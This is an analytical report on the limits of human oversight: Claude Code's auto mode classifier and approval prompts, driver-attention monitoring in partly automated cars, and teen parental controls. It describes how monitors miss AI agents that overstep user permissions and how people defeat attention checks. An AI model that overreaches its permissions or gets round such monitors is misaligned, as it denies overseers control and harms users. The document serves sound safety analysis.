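| Wrote rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than those with automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

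Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the assistant made a request. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That was reasonable, since they didn't know what the assistant would request.

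People who had written rules approved much more of the overreach they were asked about, which is harder to explain. Selection could explain some of the difference, because people who chose "never" were not asked about actions they would probably have refused. But it can't explain most of it. Even if participants would have refused every action their rules settled, the expected approval rate for the rest would be about 50%, well below the observed 67%. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

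The experiment had some weaknesses. Recruitment for the rules group continued after random assignment had ended, although the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the 94 participants from the randomised stage. No participant's real money or data was at stake. The definition of overreach was also strict enough to include calling the airport to confirm the flight, which all 31 rule-writers who received that prompt approved and many real travellers would welcome. Still, rule-writers had the highest approval rate for all seven overreach actions, including reading private messages.

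### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode in Claude Code hands most of the user's decisions to a classifier. According to Anthropic, the software checks each action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's saved rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt.
2. If no rule settles the matter, it allows actions that only read and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, to the classifier.

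The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent's excuses can't influence the decision. A quick filter that leans towards blocking checks each action first, and only flagged actions go on to a slower stage that reasons about them. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. Adding the slower stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

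When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any "always allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule for every Python command. This restores checks on many commands that users had exempted. Narrower rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force. The broad rules return when the user leaves auto mode, so someone who switches to Manual mode to be more careful may end up with no check on the commands they cover.

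After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. Users can't change either threshold.

How users phrase their instructions also affects the protection they get. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Users can also state limits, such as "don't push", but a saved rule is more reliable because the classifier may lose a stated limit when the software condenses a long conversation.

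### Evidence from real sessions

In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 testers and also compared manual approval and auto mode in real use. For the comparison, it used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. An AI model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm of that severity that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

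Auto mode was optional at the time and people chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Developers working on live systems may have stayed with manual approval because their mistakes would do more harm, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. People also give auto mode longer jobs, in which more can go wrong, and that could bias the comparison against auto mode.

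Another problem is that the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and the two modes may be flagged at different rates. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six flagged manual sessions and seven flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then be slightly worse. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions it examined. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment with testers is better evidence that the classifier catches more than people do.

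The change of default may allow a better test. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode unless someone had chosen otherwise, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic could compare the same Pro, Max and Team accounts before and after the switch, using Enterprise accounts to control for other changes over the same weeks.

In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now also start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law.

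The new default does little for people who had deliberately turned protection off. Anyone who had already set a different mode keeps it, although Claude Code may prompt them once to switch. Users of bypass mode would probably benefit most from a classifier, but many of them would have to opt in.

### Control over the reviewer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It found that the commercial products often force people to choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they may have little or no control over. In the Claude chatbot, for example, a setting labelled "Needs approval" sometimes let the model create an email draft without asking, and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. OpenAI's Codex let people turn its reviewer on and off, but only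 for all tools at once.

Michael and Roesner cite Claude Code's auto mode as another example of the problem, though Claude Code was not one of the five. The 21 research proposals didn't offer a complete solution either, because none combined little effort for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't rely on an AI model's judgement.

The criticism that users can't control the reviewer only partly applies to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes rules that force a prompt or block an action, whatever the classifier would decide. Administrators can impose blocking rules on a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Anthropic also says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

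These controls still depend on users, because someone has to anticipate the dangerous action and write the rule correctly. An administrator who adds a custom list of blocking rules but leaves out the short code that keeps the defaults will delete the built-in rules in that list. One of the lists includes the rule against sending data outside the organisation. A rule that forces a prompt also returns the decision to a person who may not read it. Human review of high-stakes changes is sensible, but it helps only if the user recognises which changes are high-stakes and examines them much more carefully than people examine ordinary prompts.

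### Fewer and better questions

Better information in the prompt seems to improve people's decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, so sending it would break the user's instruction.

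The team designed a prompt that quotes the original instruction, gives the exact file and recipient, and states the consequence: the auditor would receive a file made from raw invoice rows. In November 2026, they reported comparing this design with three others. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each design, made 12 decisions each, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| Type of prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
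|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Instruction, linked events and consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The consequence prompt had an adjusted rate of unsafe approvals 7.9 percentage points lower than a plain log containing the same facts. This advantage is uncertain, because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points in favour of the consequence prompt to 3.8 points against it. Where the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

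Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts in a morning would take nearly an hour, so detailed prompts are practical only if they are rare. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans gives some reason to hope that people will think about an occasional question.

Besides being fewer, the questions need to be about actions that are reasonably likely to be dangerous. In the August experiment, people who wrote rules received fewer prompts than those who decided on every action, yet they approved more of the overreach they were asked about. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 83% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as the early version of auto mode did in Anthropic's tests. About one blocked action in six would then be dangerous. Someone asked only about blocked actions would have much more reason to read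 the questions than someone asked about every action.

Auto mode's return to manual approval may not work so well, because it happens only after repeated blocks. Anthropic says these usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so many of the prompts people then see may be false alarms, and they could learn to approve those without reading them too. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare. Their volunteers faced six unsafe requests out of 12 in about 20 minutes, so the study can't show whether people would still read a better prompt carefully after months of harmless ones.

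## Attention monitoring in partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers, brakes and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the car makes a mistake. This is Level 2 on the standard industry scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist are Level 2 systems, and so is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, despite its name.

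Partly automated cars rely on the driver's attention as a safeguard. This demands more of the user than an approval prompt does, because the car may fail to detect a stopped lorry without giving any warning. The driver has to keep watching for a failure that may not happen for months.

Most partly automated cars monitor the driver. No sensor on the market can measure attention directly, so the car infers it from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel or from a camera that tracks the eyes and head. If these signs of attention are missing for too long, the car starts a series of alerts.

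### The alerts in Tesla's Autopilot

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how people respond to these alerts over time. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. Cameras recorded the driver, and annotators coded the video of each alert and the ten seconds before and after it.

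At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. When the sensor detected too little force, the alerts went through four stages:

| Stage | What the driver saw | Sound | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a written instruction and a flashing blue light | None | None |
| 2 | A red icon and faster flashing | One short burst | None |
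| 3 | The same red icon, with the flashing still speeding up | Two short bursts | None |
| 4 | A large red icon in the centre of the display | Continuous | The car slowed down, and Autopilot was unavailable for the rest of the drive |

The first stage could last about 15 seconds, but the car sometimes moved to the next stage sooner, and three times it skipped straight to the last. Drivers could end an alert by nudging the steering wheel, turning one of the small scroll wheels on it or pressing a stalk.

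The 14 drivers set off 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, and 98% of the alerts ended at the first stage. Mueller and colleagues estimated how the rates changed from week to week:

| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Over the month, first-stage alerts rose by 26% and escalated alerts fell by 64%. By the fourth week, drivers got an alert about every three miles, or every three minutes at 60 mph, and almost always ended it before the car made a sound.

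### Better responses and less attention

Video of the periods around first-stage alerts showed that the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. The share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating, rose by nine points. A company that tracked only escalations would miss these changes and conclude that its drivers had become more attentive.

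The 26% rise probably understates the change. About half of all first-stage alerts were false alarms, in which the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. The share of alerts that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in week one to 43% in week four. Combined with the alert rates, these shares suggest that alerts with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to roughly 190 per 1,000 miles, while alerts with a hand on the wheel fell by about a third.

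Drivers had learned how the car checked their attention, so they could let go of the wheel, wait for the silent icon, nudge the wheel and let go again. By week four they were no faster to put a hand back on the wheel, taking about 2.8 seconds, but they let go about a second sooner after the alert ended. In 3% of alerts they moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey gives the reasonable explanation that drivers will nudge the wheel if the car trains them to think that this is what paying attention means.

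The drivers kept responding reliably to the alert, so this isn't habituation, which would have weakened their response. But the signal they responded to measured the wrong thing. Coverage depends on how often drivers are watching the road, which a record of nudges can't measure.

The alert also drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because it appeared on the car's central display. They looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage alert and 56% of the time during it. Glances at the display rose from 12% to 32%.

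The evidence about where people looked over the whole month is weaker. Around first-stage alerts, glances away from both the road and the display rose by nine points, but glances at the display fell by eight, so time spent looking at the road probably changed little. About a third of the first-stage alerts had no usable eye data, often because of darkness or sunglasses. Mueller and colleagues also didn't examine attention between alerts or measure crash risk. Several short lapses might be safer than one long one, but if they become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use.

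### Slowdown and lockout

Autopilot locked out four drivers a total of 16 times, and one of them accounted for 12 of these lockouts. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds, so they may not have understood or noticed the lockout message.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the lockout deters serious misuse, because lockouts became rarer and the driver who had 12 of them began responding faster. That is plausible, since a locked-out driver loses Autopilot for the rest of the trip. But most of the evidence comes from one person, and the study had no comparison group driving without the threat of a lockout.

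A hand on the wheel didn't guarantee attention either. The video showed the driver's hands in nine of the lockouts, and in eight of those the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the first alert began but still didn't respond in time.

Slowing the car protects people if the driver is asleep or ill, but a car that stops in a live lane can be hit by other vehicles. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two 2020 Model 3s stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to the regulator confirm that a driver assistance system was engaged in each car, but the company redacted its accounts of the crashes, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars stopped because the drivers hadn't answered an alert.

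### Two studies of Volvo drivers

Two other IIHS and MIT studies measured distraction more directly, in Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist. In the first, ten people drove the car for a month. After corrections to the team's video coding, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. They were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, although this ratio may reflect a very low starting point.

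The second study followed 29 people for four weeks each. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. In the first two groups, this distraction increased between the first and second halves of the month.

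Distraction did not grow in the third group, the only drivers who had Volvo's updated attention reminders. IIHS declines to attribute the differences between the groups to the software, which is sensible because the researchers had also changed their recruitment after the second group and accepted only people who drove a lot on highways. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month, which left less room for an increase. These drivers may have reached in the first few days a level of distraction that other people took weeks to reach.

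The studies are small, and all followed people driving an unfamiliar car. They give fairly good evidence that many new users pay less attention within a month, but they can't show whether attention keeps falling after that.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise monitors drivers with a camera that tracks their eyes, which should be a stricter check than a sensor in the steering wheel. On approved highways, it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, examined two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) describes how both drivers passed the camera's check while paying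 too little attention to the road.

The system alerted drivers who had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. A 0.2-second glance back usually reset the timer. In principle, a driver could avoid alerts indefinitely by looking away for 4.8 seconds at a time and glancing back for 0.2, which would mean looking elsewhere 96% of the time. At 75 mph, a car travels about 550 feet in five seconds.

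In the first crash, in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a car hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The driver of the moving car had been following directions to a charging station. He spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen, in three glances of 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, and looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds after each one. The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

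The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, has a stricter test. To earn its top rating, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a system that met this standard should have detected his inattention.

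It is less clear whether another alert would have saved the Honda's driver. The Ford driver had already received alerts 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash, and he went back to the screen after both. A better camera system could recognise that he was distracted, but it would also need to do something more effective than repeat the alert. Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could escalate faster for drivers who have recently needed frequent reminders.

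The second crash happened in Philadelphia a week later. The driver had probably been using her phone, and had drunk alcohol and possibly used cannabis. Her car hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both their drivers. The camera system recorded her as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds. An image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel.

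NTSB investigators recreated her position in a similar car and asked another driver to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera could detect the direction of his gaze, but not that a phone was blocking his view of the road.

### What was left when the driver stopped watching

The cars had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking as possible backstops, but neither prevented the crashes. Ford told investigators that it would not expect its sensors to detect a stationary vehicle with enough certainty to trigger braking at high speed in the dark. The cruise control was also designed not to respond to stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because signs and bridges could otherwise make the car brake unnecessarily.

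The backstop was therefore weak in a situation where the car most needed an attentive driver. Its failures were also linked to the driver's, because BlueCruise worked well enough for most of a trip to make looking away feel safe, and the driver had no obvious sign that a stationary car was an exception. The owner's manual warned of other limitations but did not specifically mention this one. Drivers could also turn off automatic braking and keep using BlueCruise.

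Better automatic braking would help people whether or not they were paying attention. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least to start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car going 74 mph that began braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. According to one study the agency cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

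### Crashes the manufacturer did not know about

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, when its staff saw a post by the driver on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month afterwards, when the NTSB contacted the company. Ford's cars sent it data on BlueCruise's performance, but the data didn't include whether the airbags had gone off.

The cars also had a feature that calls the emergency services after a crash, but the driver had to switch it on and pair a phone. It worked in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio it made no call, probably because the driver had never enabled it.

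These gaps make official crash counts hard to interpret. Carmakers must report certain crashes involving partial automation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data sent by its cars, so its high count partly reflects better detection. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes, and a carmaker that doesn't know about a crash can't find out whether its attention monitoring failed.

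### Tesla relaxes its demands on drivers

Stricter monitoring annoys customers, and Tesla has been moving towards fewer interruptions. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to the company in 2025 about its statements that future updates would reduce the need for driver attention and bring fewer "nags", the alerts that tell drivers to pay attention. She also asked about a feature that appeared to encourage drowsy drivers to use Full Self-Driving, although Tesla's manuals require drivers to stay attentive.

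In December 2025, a user of X asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether drivers could text while using the latest version of FSD. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). He didn't specify which traffic conditions he meant or how long a driver could look down. A month earlier, he had told shareholders that the car was "a little strict" about eyes on the road and that texting was what people really wanted to do. Texting while driving was still illegal in nearly every US state, and Tesla still told drivers in its Model Y manual not to use handheld devices with Autopilot.

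A crash of this kind usually requires both a mistake by the car and a driver who fails to correct it. A car that makes fewer mistakes therefore needs less supervision, which is a reasonable argument for relaxing the rules as the software improves. But if the car makes half as many mistakes and the driver misses twice the share of them, the number of crashes stays the same. Mueller told Rogelberg that earlier safety assessments no longer apply once a company lets drivers text, because those assessments assumed the driver was supervising the car.

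There is also little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. An IIHS study cited by the NTSB compared Nissan and BMW models and found that cars with partial automation did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The cars were from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to current systems.

Some drivers have stopped supervising. In September 2026, NBC News reported finding 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep or otherwise disengaged in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that owners have defeated the cabin camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps while Full Self-Driving is on said that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved.

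The videos can't show how common this is, because people post the most striking ones and nobody knows how many trips they represent. They do suggest that drivers can defeat camera monitoring for long enough to fall asleep.

On 9 September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary demanding action and a reply by 30 September. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's monitoring with the camera covered or the driver wearing sunglasses. He also objected to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. Topka had raised much the same concern a year earlier.

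US regulators have so far relied mainly on recalls and investigations. Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation into 3.2 million Teslas with FSD over concerns that the system may not detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor. The NTSB has urged NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances and detects phones in the driver's line of sight, but the NTSB cannot impose this itself.

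Since July 2026, the EU has required every new car to have a system that warns distracted drivers. In April, the Dutch regulator approved FSD after 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Five other EU countries had accepted its approval by September, and an EU-wide vote was expected in October. Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch FSD on. The tutorial may correct some misunderstandings, but the people in the Tesla study had 90 minutes of training and still learned to let go of the wheel between alerts. The Dutch regulator has kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, so outside researchers can't check how it judged the attention monitoring.

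### Seat belts and the ignition interlock

The history of seat belts gives more reason for optimism about drivers' cooperation, although it began badly. After most drivers found ways to defeat the buzzers of 1972, carmakers fitted 1974 models with an interlock to meet federal rules, which kept the engine from starting unless the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Belt use in those cars rose, but many drivers disconnected the interlock or left the belt permanently buckled and sat on it. A bag of shopping on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. In October 1974, after many complaints, Congress ended the requirement and barred the regulator from requiring a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

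In 1983, only about 14% of Americans in the front seats of cars wore a seat belt. New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear one in 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same. By the early 2020s, about 91% of people in front seats wore belts. Laws, police enforcement, publicity and habit all probably contributed, but their effects are hard to separate.

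The growth in belt use made belts a stronger safeguard than airbags, which were Baker and Haddon's leading example of passive protection. NHTSA estimates that a lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45%, and that an airbag without a belt reduces it by about 14%. In 1983, when 14% of people wore belts, belts would have prevented about 6% of deaths (0.14 × 0.45), less than half of what airbags in every car could have prevented. Belts become the stronger safeguard once about 31% of people wear them, and at 91% use they would prevent about 41% of deaths.

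That last figure is too high, because people who don't wear belts are more likely to be in serious crashes. About half of the car occupants killed in the United States are unbelted. If 50 of every 100 people killed were wearing belts, and belts prevent 45% of deaths, then about 91 belted people would have died without them. Adding the 50 unbelted deaths gives 141 potentially fatal cases, and belts were worn in about 65% of them. This lowers the estimated protection to about 29%, which is still roughly twice that of an airbag alone.

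Wearing a seat belt is much easier to keep up than watching the road. Fastening it takes a couple of seconds at the start of a trip, police can see it from outside the car, and it still works if the driver stops paying attention.

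## Parental controls and teen safety settings

Parental controls take far less ongoing effort than supervising a partly automated car, but many parents never set them up, and many teens never switch on optional safety settings. Some of the clearest usage figures are for Instagram's Take a Break reminder, which isn't an AI safeguard. They became public in August 2026, when 29 US states took Instagram's owner, Meta, to trial over harm to young people.

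### Instagram's Take a Break reminder

Meta launched Take a Break on Instagram in December 2021. Teens who switched it on chose how long they would scroll before the app suggested that they do something else. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced the feature in a blog post the day before he testified to Congress about social media's effects on young people. He wrote that in early tests, more than 90% of teens who set the reminders kept them on.

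That figure is retention, and it leaves out adoption. The New Indian Express' *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026) reports that adoption reached only 1 or 2% of accounts, and that Mosseri admitted in court that Meta had not disclosed this. At 2% adoption, the share of accounts that switched the reminder on and kept it was

0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018, or 1.8%

At 1% adoption, it was 0.9%. A parent who read the blog post could easily have concluded that nine in ten teens were using the reminder, when about 2 in 100 were.

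According to Michigan Public (2026), the states also presented the court with an internal document showing that 1.8% of teens were using the feature at one point. This figure probably matches the result of the multiplication by coincidence. If the document counted only teens who still had the reminder on, it already excluded those who had turned it off, so there would be no reason to multiply by 90% again.

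Early adoption was lower still. George Volichenko, a data scientist who joined Instagram's mental wellbeing team in April 2022, measured it. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, which draws on a reporter's account from the courtroom, gives his result as roughly two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users. Novaknown's *Instagram's Teen 'Break' Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026) gives 0.18% for the first half of 2022. Meta had already lowered its target for those months from 0.6% to 0.25%, and adoption still fell short. If 90% of the teens who turned on the reminder kept it, about one teen in 600 had it on.

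The 90% figure also comes from an unusual group, teens who had found an optional setting and wanted it. Volichenko's team argued for turning the reminder on by default for younger teens, because people are far more likely to use a feature if they have to opt out of it (Fortune, 2026). This default would almost certainly have lowered retention, but it could still have raised coverage. Even if nine in ten teens had switched the reminder off, the remaining 10% would have been more than five times the 1.8%.

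Meta's leadership rejected the proposal because it expected the change to hurt the app's core metrics, according to The Next Web. This suggests that Meta expected a default reminder to change how much teens used Instagram, since a reminder that everyone ignored would have had little effect on those metrics. Volichenko said leadership also did not approve turning on Quiet Mode, another optional feature, by default for younger teens. He believes this held down adoption because the setting was hard to find, SBS reports.

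Mosseri replied that usage had "significantly improved" since the early figures, and that Meta later turned the safety features on by default in Teen Accounts, which it launched in 2024. The default solves most of the adoption problem by giving a larger share of teens a reminder, but each teen still decides whether to act on it. According to Novaknown, Instagram currently shows a notice after 60 minutes of use in a day, and the teen can dismiss it and keep scrolling.

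Parents can impose a limit that blocks the app only if they have set up supervision, a separate feature that connects their account to their teen's. Few had done so before Teen Accounts. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that fewer than 10% of teens on Instagram had supervision switched on at the end of 2022. Of those teens, only a single-digit percentage had a parent who had adjusted any settings, which works out to fewer than one in 100 teens on Instagram. The share may be much higher now, but Mosseri told the court he couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed how many teen accounts had parental controls on.

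The trial ended on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. The proposed settlement would put a "hard cap" on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, end push notifications during weekday school hours, and require "robust" age checks (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Teens could not dismiss a hard cap as they can the reminder, but the cap would apply only to users whom Meta had correctly identified as children.

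### Linking a parent to a ChatGPT account

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Either the parent or the teen invites the other to link accounts, and the controls begin only when the other person accepts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either of them can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teen does so, OpenAI notifies the parent, but the parent can no longer manage the teen's settings or receive safety alerts.

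The parent never sees the teen's conversations. This probably makes teens more willing to link their accounts, and some have good reason to keep a conversation about their family private. A parent who learns that the teen has unlinked can ask why, which somewhat deters unlinking. But a teen who wants to talk about self-harm without a parent finding out has an obvious reason to refuse the invitation, and OpenAI designed the alerts for such teens.

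The share of minors' ChatGPT accounts linked to a parent's is unknown. *OpenAI adds to parental controls* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it could not provide this figure when it expanded the controls in July 2026. Lawyers for families suing the company had already objected that the controls work only if parents know their children are using ChatGPT. Instagram's figures give some reason to expect a low share, but news coverage of suicides may have made parents more worried about chatbots than they ever were about scrolling through social media.

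In the original design, some protection against harmful content also depended on linking. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes extra limits on graphic content, sexual or violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals, which took effect once a parent and teen connected their accounts. OpenAI has since made these limits the default for every account it identifies as a teen's. It announced the current set of protections, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. Nobody has to turn the set on, but some of its parts still need a linked parent:

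| Protection | No linked parent | Linked parent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sensitive content | On, and the teen can't turn them off | On, though the parent may be able to turn them off |
| Homework and break reminders | On | On |
| Study hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode | Off unless the teen schedules them | Off unless the teen or parent schedules them |
| Quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | Off unless the teen schedules them | Off unless the parent schedules them |
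| Safety alerts to a parent | Unavailable | On, starting up to a few hours after linking |
| A parent's power to turn off voice or image generation | Unavailable | Available, with both features on until the parent acts |

The limits on sensitive content are almost automatic, because they don't require a parent to act and the teen can't remove them. The alerts depend on the most people. A parent and teen must link their accounts and keep them linked, OpenAI's systems must detect a serious concern, a trained reviewer must confirm it in cases of self-harm or disordered eating, and the parent must read the message and respond well. Quiet hours require linked accounts and a parent to set a schedule.

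### How well the teen protections worked in tests

The most detailed outside test of these protections is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families. The institute, a research group within the non-profit, ran more than 4,000 prompts to compare ChatGPT before and after the August launch, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. Most of the accounts belonged to invented users aged 13 to 17, some with a linked parent and some without. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

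OpenAI disputes the findings. According to KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, OpenAI and other companies whose products Common Sense Media evaluates help fund the group. That funding gives the group no obvious reason to be too harsh. The before-and-after design is a bigger concern, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the comparison can't separate the effects of such changes from those of the teen settings.

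#### Alerts to parents

To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen accounts with no history and linked each one to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers in crisis, one of them a 14-year-old asking for help planning a suicide. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

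Accounts that testers used for weeks did produce some alerts. Before the launch, testers used one linked account, belonging to a fictional 13-year-old, to send 990 prompts. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource such as a hotline. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. After the launch, testers used a different account to send 450 prompts, of which 251 warranted a resource. That account also produced two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that topic.

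The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on a history of troubling conversations rather than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teen who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a suicide plan without ChatGPT alerting their parent.

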